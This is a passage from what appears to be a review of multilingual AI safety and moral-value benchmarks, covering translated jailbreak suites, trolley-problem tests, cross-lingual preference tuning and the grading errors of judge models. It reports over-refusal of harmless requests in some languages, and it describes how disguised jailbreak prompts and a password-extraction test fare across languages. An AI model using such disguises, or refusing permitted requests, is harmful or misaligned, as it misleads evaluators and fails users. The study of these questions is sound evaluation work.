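A lower risk score does not necessarily mean that a model is more careful. Refusals were about 7 percentage points more common in Korean, but some models also refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. Even with refusals excluded, 12 of the 14 models scored significantly lower in Korean because their answers contained less of the harmful content that the judges were looking for. A model may also score lower because it knows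 less about a Korean military site than about an American one.

Experts had refined many of the prompts by trying them repeatedly on models from American developers, mostly disguising the request with role-play, stories or emotional appeals. Translation may spoil a disguise that depends on wording and pace. To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. The table shows the average drop from English to Korean, in percentage points, in risk score for the disguised requests and in the share of requests answered for the plain ones.

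| Models | Disguised requests | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source (5) | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Open-source (5) | 13.7 | −6.0 |

Without the disguises, the open-source models answered harmful requests more often in Korean than in English, as earlier translated suites suggested they would. They had seemed safe in Korean largely because the disguises no longer worked in that language. The closed-source models remained safer in Korean, so something else must be making them cautious, perhaps their safety training.

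Korean looks safe in ROK-FORTRESS but unsafe in XL-SafetyBench, where South Korea had the second-highest unsafe-response rate. This may be partly because of how the prompts were written. In XL-SafetyBench, an attacker model revised its disguised prompts in Korean until they succeeded, while for ROK-FORTRESS, experts wrote prompts in English and translators put them into Korean. The two suites also cover different harms and test mostly different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

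Changing the setting doesn't always make prompts less effective. *CAGE* (2026) keeps the structure of an attack and fills it with local content, and reports that its Korean prompts revealed more weaknesses than direct translations did. Lee and colleagues point out that a language model generated those prompts and that they cover broader categories of harm, whereas their own translators changed only the references and kept the intent. Adding a new local scheme to a prompt may strengthen the attack more than adding only a Korean place name would.

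ROK-FORTRESS covers only one language pair, and extending it is expensive because each new pair needs expert translators. English and Arabic would be a useful next pair. Testing four versions of each prompt, with disguises refined equally in both languages, could show how much of the UAE's 57.0 percent comes from Arabic and how much from the setting.

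## Testing values and moral judgements across languages

A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb should refuse in every language. It is much less clear whether it should give the same advice in every language to a woman who has a job offer abroad and a sick father who wants her at home. People disagree about such questions, and the balance of opinion differs between populations. Testers therefore have to decide what they want before they can score anything. They may want consistency, which means the same answers in every language, or local fit, which means answers that match those of the people who speak each language. (XL-SafetyBench's cultural scenarios check whether a model notices a local norm. The tests here ask which side it takes.)

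### Two populations and one dilemma

Suppose 80 percent of speakers of language A think the woman should stay with her father, but only 30 percent of speakers of language B do. Testers ask five hypothetical models the question many times in each language and record how often each model advises her to stay.

| What the model gives | "Stay" in A | "Stay" in B | Gap between languages | Average distance from the speakers |
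|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compromise in both languages | 55% | 55% | 0 | 25 |
| B's opinion in both languages | 30% | 30% | 0 | 25 |
| Each population's own opinion | 80% | 30% | 50 | 0 |
| The two opinions swapped | 30% | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| Each population's majority answer | 100% | 0% | 100 | 25 |

Testers who want local fit would choose the model that gives each population's own opinion, despite its 50-point gap. They couldn't identify that model from the gap alone, because the model with the opinions swapped has the same gap and is wrong about every population.

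No model can satisfy both aims here. If h is the share of people who say "stay" and m is the share of the model's answers that do, then

$$|h_A - h_B| \le |h_A - m_A| + |m_A - m_B| + |m_B - h_B|$$

The left side is 50 points, so a model with no gap between languages must be at least 25 points away from the speakers on average. Closing the gap and matching the speakers conflict only to the extent that the populations disagree, so the problem hardly arises for bomb-making.

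The model that always gives the majority answer never gives either minority's answer, so its answers are 25 points away from the speakers'. But a test that treats the majority answer as correct would give it full marks. Some real tests compare models with the spread of human opinion and others with the majority, so the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

Judging answers by local fit also has problems, because a population may hold prejudices that a developer doesn't want a model to repeat, and many languages are spoken in several countries. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore separate issues that have a recognised norm from contested ones. On contested issues, they say an answer should respect local law and feeling, include the missing viewpoints and avoid pushing a single opinion. A model that only tells the woman to stay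 would fail that standard in both languages. Their benchmark asks finished models to judge other people's answers in 14 languages, so it doesn't measure the models' own stances.

### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The largest test of local fit builds on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million judgements on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, from people in more than 200 countries. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned this into a text benchmark called MultiTP. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. Each version appears with its two options in both orders, which makes 98,440 prompts.

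The dilemmas cover six contrasts: humans and pets, more and fewer lives, women and men, young and old, fit and unfit, and high and low social status. For each contrast, the researchers recorded how often a model spared the group named first. This gives six numbers between 0 and 1 for the model, which they compared with the same six numbers for people:

$$\text{Misalignment} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6} (p_{\text{human},i} - p_{\text{model},i})^2}$$

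The score runs from 0, a perfect match, to about 2.45. The human data are sorted by country and the model's answers by language, so the researchers weighted each language by its number of speakers in each country.

Of the 19 models, only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a difference of about 24 percentage points on every contrast. GPT-4o mini was furthest from the human answers, mainly because it chose the same side nearly every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people sometimes spared the pets.

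This score penalises a model for following the majority. Suppose that people favour one side 75 percent of the time on all six contrasts. A model that always takes the majority side differs from the human rate by 0.25 on each contrast, which gives a misalignment of 0.61. A model that always picks whichever group is listed first favours each side half the time, so it also differs by 0.25 on each contrast and gets the same score. The test therefore can't distinguish a model with firm majority views from one with no views.

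High scores are also hard to interpret, because a model's percentages can match the human ones without reflecting a range of moral opinion. The human percentages reflect disagreement between people. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so a model that spares the young 75 percent of the time is choosing differently in different dilemmas. It may be responding to details such as the number of people or the order of the options.

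Jin and colleagues found that most models did no worse in less widely spoken languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, an average of 0.54. The average was 0.53 over six smaller languages, including Luxembourgish (0.37) and Icelandic (0.58). But the researchers measured a language's resources by its number of speakers, which, as the case of Urdu shows, is a poor guide to the amount of training text, so the result doesn't quite show that models do no worse in low-resource languages.

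The models chose differently in different languages. When the researchers grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's choices, the groups didn't look much like cultural regions. English, Finnish and Chinese fell into one group, and Hungarian, Kazakh and Uyghur into another. In a group that included Georgian, Filipino and Maltese, the model gave more weight to the lives of animals.

Some of this variation probably has little to do with language. In a separate check on two Llama models in 14 languages, the researchers reworded the prompts in five ways and found that two wordings in the same language led to the same choice 81 percent of the time. If rewording alone changes about one choice in five, translation will change some choices too, even in a model with the same values in every language.

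Refusals also complicate the results. GPT-3 refused 12.1 percent of the dilemmas, and newer models refused considerably more, especially on sensitive contrasts such as gender. The researchers wrote the opening words of each answer so that the model only had to name a group. In four open models they also suppressed refusals directly, and the models' choices moved closer to human ones.

### Judgements from speakers of each language

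MultiTP has to use where people live as a proxy for what speakers of a language think. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, asked speakers directly. Their dataset, UniMoral, contains dilemmas that a language model wrote in the style of classic psychology tests, and others based on Reddit posts. Kumar and Jurgens machine-translated the dilemmas from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and checked the translations by hand. Three speakers of each language then chose between two possible actions in each dilemma.

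In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models on UniMoral, along with two English datasets and a Chinese one that they had translated into the other languages. For UniMoral, they counted the answer chosen by most of the three annotators as correct. The models matched English speakers best, even though the test compared the answers in each language with those of its own speakers. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

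Moral disagreement alone can't explain such a low Hindi score. The people in UniMoral chose the two actions about equally often, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Always picking the first action would get half the dilemmas right but score 0.33, the average of an F1 of 0.67 for that action and 0 for the other. We would expect the Hindi result if models kept choosing the same option or often failed to give a usable answer. That would be a serious failure for Hindi speakers, but it wouldn't be evidence about the models' values in Hindi.

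The other scores are hard to interpret without knowing how far the speakers agree with each other. Three people are a small sample. If 70 percent of a population prefers one action, the majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it with a probability of

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A model that always predicted the population's true preference would then match only 78 percent of the labels, or 65 percent with a 60–40 split. A model may therefore score lower in Russian than in English partly because Russian speakers are more divided.

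Farid and colleagues argue that UniMoral rules out translation as the main cause of the English advantage, because its labels come from native speakers. But its dilemmas were written in English or adapted from English posts. A clumsy Hindi translation would have confused the annotators as well as the models, though perhaps not in the same way. Farid and colleagues also checked the translations of their other datasets and found that most of the meaning survived.

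On the Chinese dataset, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. They therefore gained no advantage from reading the questions in the original Chinese, even though Chinese annotators had labelled them. On the English datasets, the models did best in English.

The models' explanations for their choices differed less across languages than the choices themselves. Farid and colleagues had a judge model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the 13 models, by ethical theory. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in five of the six languages. In Hindi, the most common was deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. The researchers see this as broadly consistent with an emphasis on duty in South Asia.

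The answers of UniMoral's annotators give little reason to think that Qwen had picked up local ways of reasoning. When Kumar and Jurgens asked them which principles lay behind their choices, Russian speakers leaned towards duty, and Hindi speakers gave particular weight to people's rights. Qwen's explanations in Russian, however, were mostly utilitarian. The comparison is loose because the annotators rated four principles, while the judge model chose among ten theories.

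### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When such a model receives a dilemma in Chinese and reasons in Chinese, the input language or the reasoning language could change its verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two with the same kind of four-way design that ROK-FORTRESS uses for language and setting. The researchers presented each dilemma in English and in Chinese, and told the model to reason in English or in Chinese.

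Researchers tested models on 847 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and on 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese benchmark. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

If Y is the percentage of dilemmas in which the model says that the person behaved badly, the effect of the reasoning language is

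$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|Y_{\text{En,Zh}} - Y_{\text{En,En}}\big| + \big|Y_{\text{Zh,Zh}} - Y_{\text{Zh,En}}\big|\Big)$$

where the first subscript is the language of the story and the second is the language of the reasoning. The effect of the story's language follows the same pattern with the roles exchanged. Over the nine models that completed all four conditions, changing the reasoning language moved the share of harsh verdicts by 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas the figures were 6.9 and 3.3.

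Li and colleagues also counted flips, meaning dilemmas on which the verdict changed. For most models, changing the reasoning language and changing the story's language caused similar numbers of flips, and for four models the story's language caused clearly more on the Chinese dilemmas. Changing the reasoning language had a larger effect on the share of harsh verdicts because more of its flips went in the same direction. If 200 of 1,000 verdicts flip, 100 each way, the share of harsh verdicts stays the same. If 135 become lenient and 65 become harsh, the share falls by 7 points.

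The largest flip rate for each model ranged from 16.2 percent for GLM-4.6 to 36.5 percent for Ernie 4.5, both Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4's largest flip rate was 19.0 percent, although its overall share of harsh verdicts moved by less than 3 points with either kind of change. The overall share alone would make Claude look very consistent, even though a user asking about a particular quarrel could get a different verdict in the other language.

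Switching to Chinese made models more lenient on average, which doesn't look like an adaptation to Chinese opinion. The 13 models in the wider comparison already gave harsh verdicts on an average of only 29.7 percent of the Chinese dilemmas, while the labels from the original Chinese benchmark imply 50 percent. Greater leniency in Chinese moved most models further from 50 percent.

Li and colleagues found that the relative weight models gave to considerations such as harm and loyalty stayed much the same across conditions, and they describe the change as one of severity rather than values. Reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, so the models may have reasoned less about each case. Some models didn't follow the instruction to reason in English when the story was in Chinese. Among those that did, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the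 story's language on the Chinese dilemmas, rather than twice.

### Values in real conversations

Chatbot users rarely ask for a decision about whom a car should hit. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead examines the values its models express in ordinary use. The study analysed 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as feedback or advice. It divided the sample equally among three models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

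Claude labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction. From the values that tended to appear together, the researchers derived four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution (getting the task done in a polished way). These scales capture only 15 percent of the variation in the labels.

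Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke, use polite phrases and affirm people's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

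However, nobody in the study sent the same plan in both languages. Testers using matched prompts change only the language of a request, but in observed conversations users choose both the request and the language. If Hindi speakers more often bring a first idea and Russian speakers a finished proposal, Claude may encourage the ideas and criticise the proposals even if it treats the two languages the same. The researchers reduced much of this problem by controlling statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but differences within a category such as "business feedback" can remain.

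Those controls may also remove part of the effect they are meant to isolate. In a long conversation, a user may become warmer because Claude was warm first. Adjusting for the user's warmth would then hide some of Claude's own effect.

The labelling could introduce its own bias if the labelling model detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026), Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. The check covered only the labels, so to test Claude's behaviour in the same way, the researchers would have to translate the users' opening messages and collect new answers.

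Observed conversations show what users in each language receive, including habits of tone that a forced choice between two actions would miss. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages, but suggests that its training may instil consistent values more effectively in languages with more data. It is also unsure how many of the differences to remove, since speakers of different languages may expect different manners from an adviser.

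### Tuning and testing in one language

MultiTP, *One Model, Many Morals*, the study of reasoning languages and Anthropic's study all test finished models, without comparing them to versions from before tuning. They show that the models' moral answers vary with language, but not whether preference tuning causes the variation.

Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in French and English in *HISTOIRESMORALES*. They started from 12,000 short English stories, each with a social norm, a situation, a moral action and an immoral one. In one story, a young man who is out with friends either answers a call from his parents or ignores it. They used GPT-3.5 to translate the stories and adapt them to France, for example by changing the name Todd to Tanguy and a tip in dollars to euros. Four French annotators reviewed a sample of 500 norms and found 98 percent acceptable in France.

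The researchers first asked finished models to choose between the two actions. When the prompt included the norm, a Mistral model chose the moral action in 94 percent of the English stories and 84 percent of the French ones. Llama 3.1 8B chose it in 98 percent of the English stories and 97 percent of the French ones, but declined to answer for about four times as many French stories as English ones.

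They then applied DPO to the base version of Mistral 7B, with the moral action as the preferred answer in some runs and the immoral action in others. As few as 84 examples had a visible effect, and with 840 the model favoured the action it was trained to prefer almost every time. The model was slightly easier to influence in English than in French.

The researchers determined which action a model "favoured" by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the text of each action, and DPO trains exactly these probabilities. By this measure, the chat version of Mistral had no clear preference for moral actions in either language, although it usually chose them when asked. The experiment therefore shows that DPO easily changes which story ending a model assigns a higher probability, but it doesn't show that the model would give immoral advice.

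It also doesn't test transfer between languages. The researchers tuned the model in French and tested it in French, then did the same in English. The stories are parallel, so the researchers could easily test transfer by running the English-tuned model on the French ones.

*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) had even better material for such a test. It used 12,000 dilemmas written by GPT-4o, each of which sets two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling is lying about homework and must decide whether to tell their parents. Google Translate produced the Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese versions.

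When not told which value to prefer, GPT-5 mini chose fairly consistently across the five languages. It favored justice over autonomy in 68 to 74 percent of cases, honesty over autonomy in 70 to 73 percent, and honesty over justice in 57 to 65 percent. How well it followed instructions varied more by language. When told to put honesty before justice, it did so in 92 percent of the Chinese dilemmas and 86 percent of the English ones. In Hindi it did so in only 62 percent, slightly less often than without the instruction. A model may thus have similar default values in two languages but be much harder to steer in one of them.

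The tuning experiments used two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Before tuning, both mostly picked whichever option came first. After supervised fine-tuning or DPO towards one value, they chose that value in more than 98 percent of new dilemmas in every language. They also did well on 60 dilemmas written by people, where supervised fine-tuning reached over 90 percent.

Agarwal and Choudhury then tried to reverse a learned preference without further training. Subtracting a base model's weights from a tuned model's weights gives a task vector, a record of everything that tuning changed. Simply reversing this vector produced gibberish, because tuning had also taught the model to answer in the right format. To find the part responsible for format, they took two models tuned towards opposite preferences and averaged their task vectors, so that the preferences roughly cancelled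 out. They removed that part from the original vector and reversed what was left:

$$\theta_{\text{reversed}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{format}} - \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{preference}}$$

θ is a model's weights, Δ is a change in those weights, and γ₁ and γ₂ are strengths the researchers chose by trial. In the larger model, the reversed version usually reached at least 96 percent of the accuracy that direct tuning would have achieved. The lowest figure was 85 percent, for honesty against justice in Hindi.

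The paper uses "transfer" for a preference moving from one direction to the other, not from one language to another. Each model was tuned and tested in a single language. High accuracy in all five languages shows that a small model can learn a value in Hindi from Hindi examples. It doesn't show whether English examples would have taught the model anything in Hindi, or whether the change in weights for "honesty first" is similar in both languages.

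### Tuning in one language and testing in another

Earlier work tested ordinary fine-tuning across languages. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) further trained mT5, a small multilingual model from Google, on plain text in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran. Before and after this training, the model filled in 237 statements in 13 languages, adapted from the World Values Survey, choosing, for example, whether it is "important" or "unimportant" to do interesting work.

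Training on just 2,000 sentences of religious text changed between 9 and 43 percent of the answers, depending on the training and test languages. Training in Korean can therefore change a model's answers to questions about values in German. In each test language, mostly the same answers changed whichever language was used for training, and on average only 14 percent of the changes were unique to one training language, so the model doesn't seem to have carried Korean values into its German answers. The most likely explanation is that the model had only a weak preference on those questions, so almost any training could change its answers. This training was not preference tuning, because it included no feedback on which answers were better.

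A newer experiment rewarded particular answers in training, though still without DPO or RLHF. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had models reason about dilemmas, then trained them on the reasoning that led to the correct answer. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the values of a character described in the dilemma, so the training taught models to apply given values rather than to hold new ones. Lee and colleagues report that transfer between languages followed similarity in linguistic structure rather than in culture. If preference tuning works the same way, a moral stance taught in one language could spread to a structurally similar one whose speakers don't share it.

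*Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) is the most direct test of preference tuning. It separates the language of the tuning data from the origin of its moral judgements. The JCM dataset contains short sentences that people in Japan labelled as morally wrong or acceptable, and ETHICS is a similar English dataset from the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other language, which made four sets of 14,000 examples. He then used DPO to tune three Japanese models on each set, with the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. The table gives the models' accuracy, in percent, on new JCM sentences in Japanese.

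| Tuning data | Language | Judgements from | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.6 | 42.9 | 56.8 |
| JCM | Japanese | Japan | 78.4 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| JCM, translated | English | Japan | 67.7 | 70.3 | 76.3 |
| ETHICS, translated | Japanese | US, Canada, Britain | 49.1 | 63.2 | 75.5 |
| ETHICS | English | US, Canada, Britain | 53.4 | 67.0 | 70.8 |

The two English rows test transfer to a language absent from the tuning data. Tuning on English examples of Japanese judgements raised accuracy in Japanese by 12 to 27 points for all three models. Tuning on English examples of Western judgements raised it for llm-jp and Swallow but lowered it slightly for CALM2.

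The models' scores depended more on whose judgements they learned from than on the language those judgements were written in. Writing the Japanese judgements in English instead of Japanese lowered the three models' average score by 6 points, while replacing them with Western judgements written in Japanese lowered it by 15. This suggests that translating English preference data into a user's language, as developers often do, may not solve the larger problem of whose judgements the data contains.

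Both effects are less certain than they look in the table. JCM sentences resemble each other in topic and style as well as in moral outlook, which gives any model tuned on JCM an advantage on the JCM test. The tuned models may also have improved on the untuned ones partly by learning the answer format. Before tuning, llm-jp was right less than half the time on a question with two possible answers, so learning the format could account for a good deal of its gain.

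Transfer from Japanese to English was inconsistent. Tuning on the Japanese JCM data raised Swallow's accuracy on ETHICS in English from 58.9 to 78.8 percent, higher than after tuning on ETHICS itself, but lowered CALM2's from 75.4 to 46.6 percent. Jinnai suggests that feedback transfers across languages more easily in Swallow because it is based on Llama 2, a mostly English model.

In a second experiment, Jinnai tuned CALM2 on general preferences instead of moral labels. He translated English chatbot requests into Japanese, used CALM2 to generate two answers to each, and used a reward model to choose the better one. About 80 percent of the reward model's training messages were in English or Spanish and 0.4 percent in Japanese. Accuracy on JCM rose from 55.6 to 72.1 percent, less than with Japanese moral judgements but far more than with translated Western ones. The preferences were largely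 foreign, but the tuning was in Japanese, so this result doesn't test transfer to an untrained language.

This tuning included no English, and CALM2's accuracy on ETHICS, which is in English, fell from 75.4 to 61.2 percent. Jinnai writes in the paper's conclusion that accuracy improved on both datasets, but the reported results show this drop. Jinnai also noticed that the tuned model wrote less fluent English, so the drop may reflect weaker English rather than a change in its moral judgements.

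## Grading answers in many languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri had 18 bilingual annotators grade 3,000 of the 60,000 answers from the IndicSafe test and used GPT-4o to grade the rest. Most large multilingual tests also use a model for most of the grading, so their scores depend on how accurately that model separates harmful answers from harmless ones in each language.

### People, classifiers and judge models

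Native speakers notice veiled threats and local slurs, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A toxicity classifier is a small model that scores how insulting or hateful a text is. It suits tests of whether a model continues a prompt with toxic text, but it would give a low score to polite instructions for making a bomb.

Guard models cover more kinds of harm, but not equally well in every language. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) had guard models classify prompts in ten African languages as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the models had F1 scores of 53.1 percent or less. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, since about half of the prompts were safe.

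A judge model follows written grading instructions, which testers can adapt to any set of labels. It can grade an answer in the original language or in English translation. The MultiJail and XSafety teams chose translation, which helps if the judge reads English best. But translation software can turn gibberish into a plausible sentence, or lose the word that made an answer harmful. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o graded more accurately without translation in preliminary experiments. The choice doesn't always change the result. Yoon and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated 2,700 of their helpfulness comparisons on answers translated back into English.

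### Four labels instead of two

Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in each of two languages, and a perfect grader sorts the answers:

| | Refusal | Safe help | Unsafe help | Non-engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 55 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Language B | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Safe help is a useful answer that doesn't assist the harm, such as suggesting free software to someone who wants pirated software. If answers are labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", the model scores 90 percent safe in both language A and language B. But among answers that engage with the request, a quarter are unsafe in B, compared with about a tenth in A.

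Azime and colleagues use the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where a model avoids harm only because it writes a language badly, and they found it often in African languages. Like XL-SafetyBench, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* has a separate label for invalid answers, but it reports only the unsafe-response rates, so readers can't tell how many of the remaining answers were refusals.

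### How a judge's errors create a gap

A judge's hit rate, h, is the share of truly unsafe answers that it flags as unsafe. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of truly safe answers that it flags. If U is the true unsafe-response rate, the judge will report, on average,

$$R = hU + f(1-U)$$

Imagine a model that answers 20 percent of harmful prompts unsafely in both English and language X. The judge catches 95 percent of the unsafe answers in English but only 60 percent in X, where it misses harm that hides in idiom or slang. Its false-alarm rate is 2.5 percent in both. For 1,000 answers in each language, this gives:

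| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe answers that the judge flags | 190 | 120 |
| Safe answers that the judge flags | 20 | 20 |
| Reported unsafe-response rate | 21.0% | 14.0% |

The model appears 7 points safer in X, although it behaves identically in both languages. Subtracting one reported rate from the other shows where the false gap comes from:

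$$R_X - R_E = U(h_X - h_E) + (1-U)(f_X - f_E)$$

Here the first term is 0.2 × (−0.35), or −7 points, and the second is zero. The second term matters more when nearly all of a model's answers are safe. If the true rate of unsafe answers were 2 percent in both languages, the hit rates were equal, and the false-alarm rates were 1 percent in English and 6 percent in X, then X would look 4.9 points less safe than English. False alarms are therefore especially likely to distort the small gaps that testers find in strong models.

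A judge with the same error rates in every language creates no false gaps between languages, but it shrinks real ones. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by h − f, where h is the share of unsafe answers the judge catches and f is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. If h is 80 percent and f is 5 percent, the judge would measure a true gap of 12 points as 9.

The share of unsafe answers a judge catches means little without the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of seven safety judges in Chinese, the guard model PolyGuard was good at catching unsafe answers to some role-play attacks, but it also flagged more than 98 percent of the safe answers to three of those attacks.

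### Correcting the score with human grades

Solving the first equation for U gives a way to correct the reported rate:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{R - f}{h - f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for LLM judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it works only if the judge is better than chance, meaning h is greater than f.

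Testers can estimate h and f by having native speakers grade a sample that the judge has also graded. Suppose people grade another 200 answers in X and find 40 unsafe, of which the judge flagged 24, and 160 safe, of which it flagged 4. The hit rate is 60 percent and the false-alarm rate is 2.5 percent, so the corrected rate in X is (14.0 − 2.5) / (60 − 2.5), or 20 percent. In English the judge flagged 38 of the 40 unsafe answers, and the same calculation lowers the rate from 21 percent to 20 percent. The corrected rates are equal, so the original gap came from the judge's errors.

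The correction adds uncertainty, because h and f come from small samples. If the judge grades n answers, and the human sample contains m₁ unsafe answers and m₀ safe ones, the variance of the corrected rate is about

$$\frac{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{n} + \hat{U}^2\,\dfrac{h(1-h)}{m_1} + (1-\hat{U})^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(h-f)^2}$$

In the example, this gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points in English and 7 in X. The corrected gap is zero, with a margin of 8 points. The uncorrected gap of −7 was wrong, even though its margin was only 3 points.

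The human grades alone would have given a margin of 5.5 points in each language, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts improve the estimate in English but make it worse in X. Lee and colleagues work out the general conditions under which a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human grades alone, and a judge that misses two-fifths of the unsafe answers easily fails to meet them.

Measuring the judge's errors only in English saves money, but using those error rates for other languages can make the estimates worse. In the example, applying the English error rates to X would give a corrected rate of 12.4 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 14 percent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models on English biology questions. For one judge, the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate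 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, reusing one model's error rates for the other produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. A judge's error rates may well differ as much between languages as they did between those two models.

A judge's errors can also vary within a language. If it catches bomb recipes but misses tax fraud, its hit rate will be lower on a suite with more tax fraud. The formula still works when the share of unsafe answers changes, but not when their kinds do, so the human-labelled sample should come from the same suite and model as the answers to be scored.

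### The safety institutes' joint exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how judges fail in particular languages. It describes a joint test by members of an international network of government AI safety institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, though they did not translate the full set into every language.

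Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarised the exercise in February 2025, and Japan AISI announced the full report that July. The January 2026 edition therefore describes tests that were about a year old, on models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Human evaluators judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's acceptable, and results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of those in English. These scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison of a judge model with native speakers is more useful, because anyone can repeat the procedure with newer systems.

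The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. The rate was 5 percent or lower in the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, so low-resource languages were not always the hardest to grade. These rates probably mix disagreements about harm with disagreements about what counts as a refusal, since the French team reports 97 percent agreement on whether answers were acceptable.

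The Japanese team published full counts for 400 answers from each model on one set of prompts, so readers can calculate the judge's error rates.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, also unacceptable to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
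| Of these, refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge's hit rate was 51 percent for the first model and 37 percent for the second, and it raised no false alarms. It put the share of unacceptable answers at 10.3 and 2.8 percent, when the annotators' figures were 20.3 and 7.5. Correcting the second model's score with the hit rate from the first would give 5.4 percent, better than no correction but still too low. (With only 30 unacceptable answers, chance could explain the difference between the two hit rates.)

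The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the annotator rejected it. In a French example, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret refused to reveal it, then said that the password was not "Delta012". The judge counted this answer as a success.

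The judge also miscounted refusals. In Farsi, where a blunt no can seem rude, models often explained first and declined later, and the judge missed these late refusals. The Kenyan team found the opposite in Kiswahili, where the judge counted significantly more refusals than the annotators did. Comparing the judge's refusal rates in the two languages would therefore exaggerate any extra refusals in Kiswahili.

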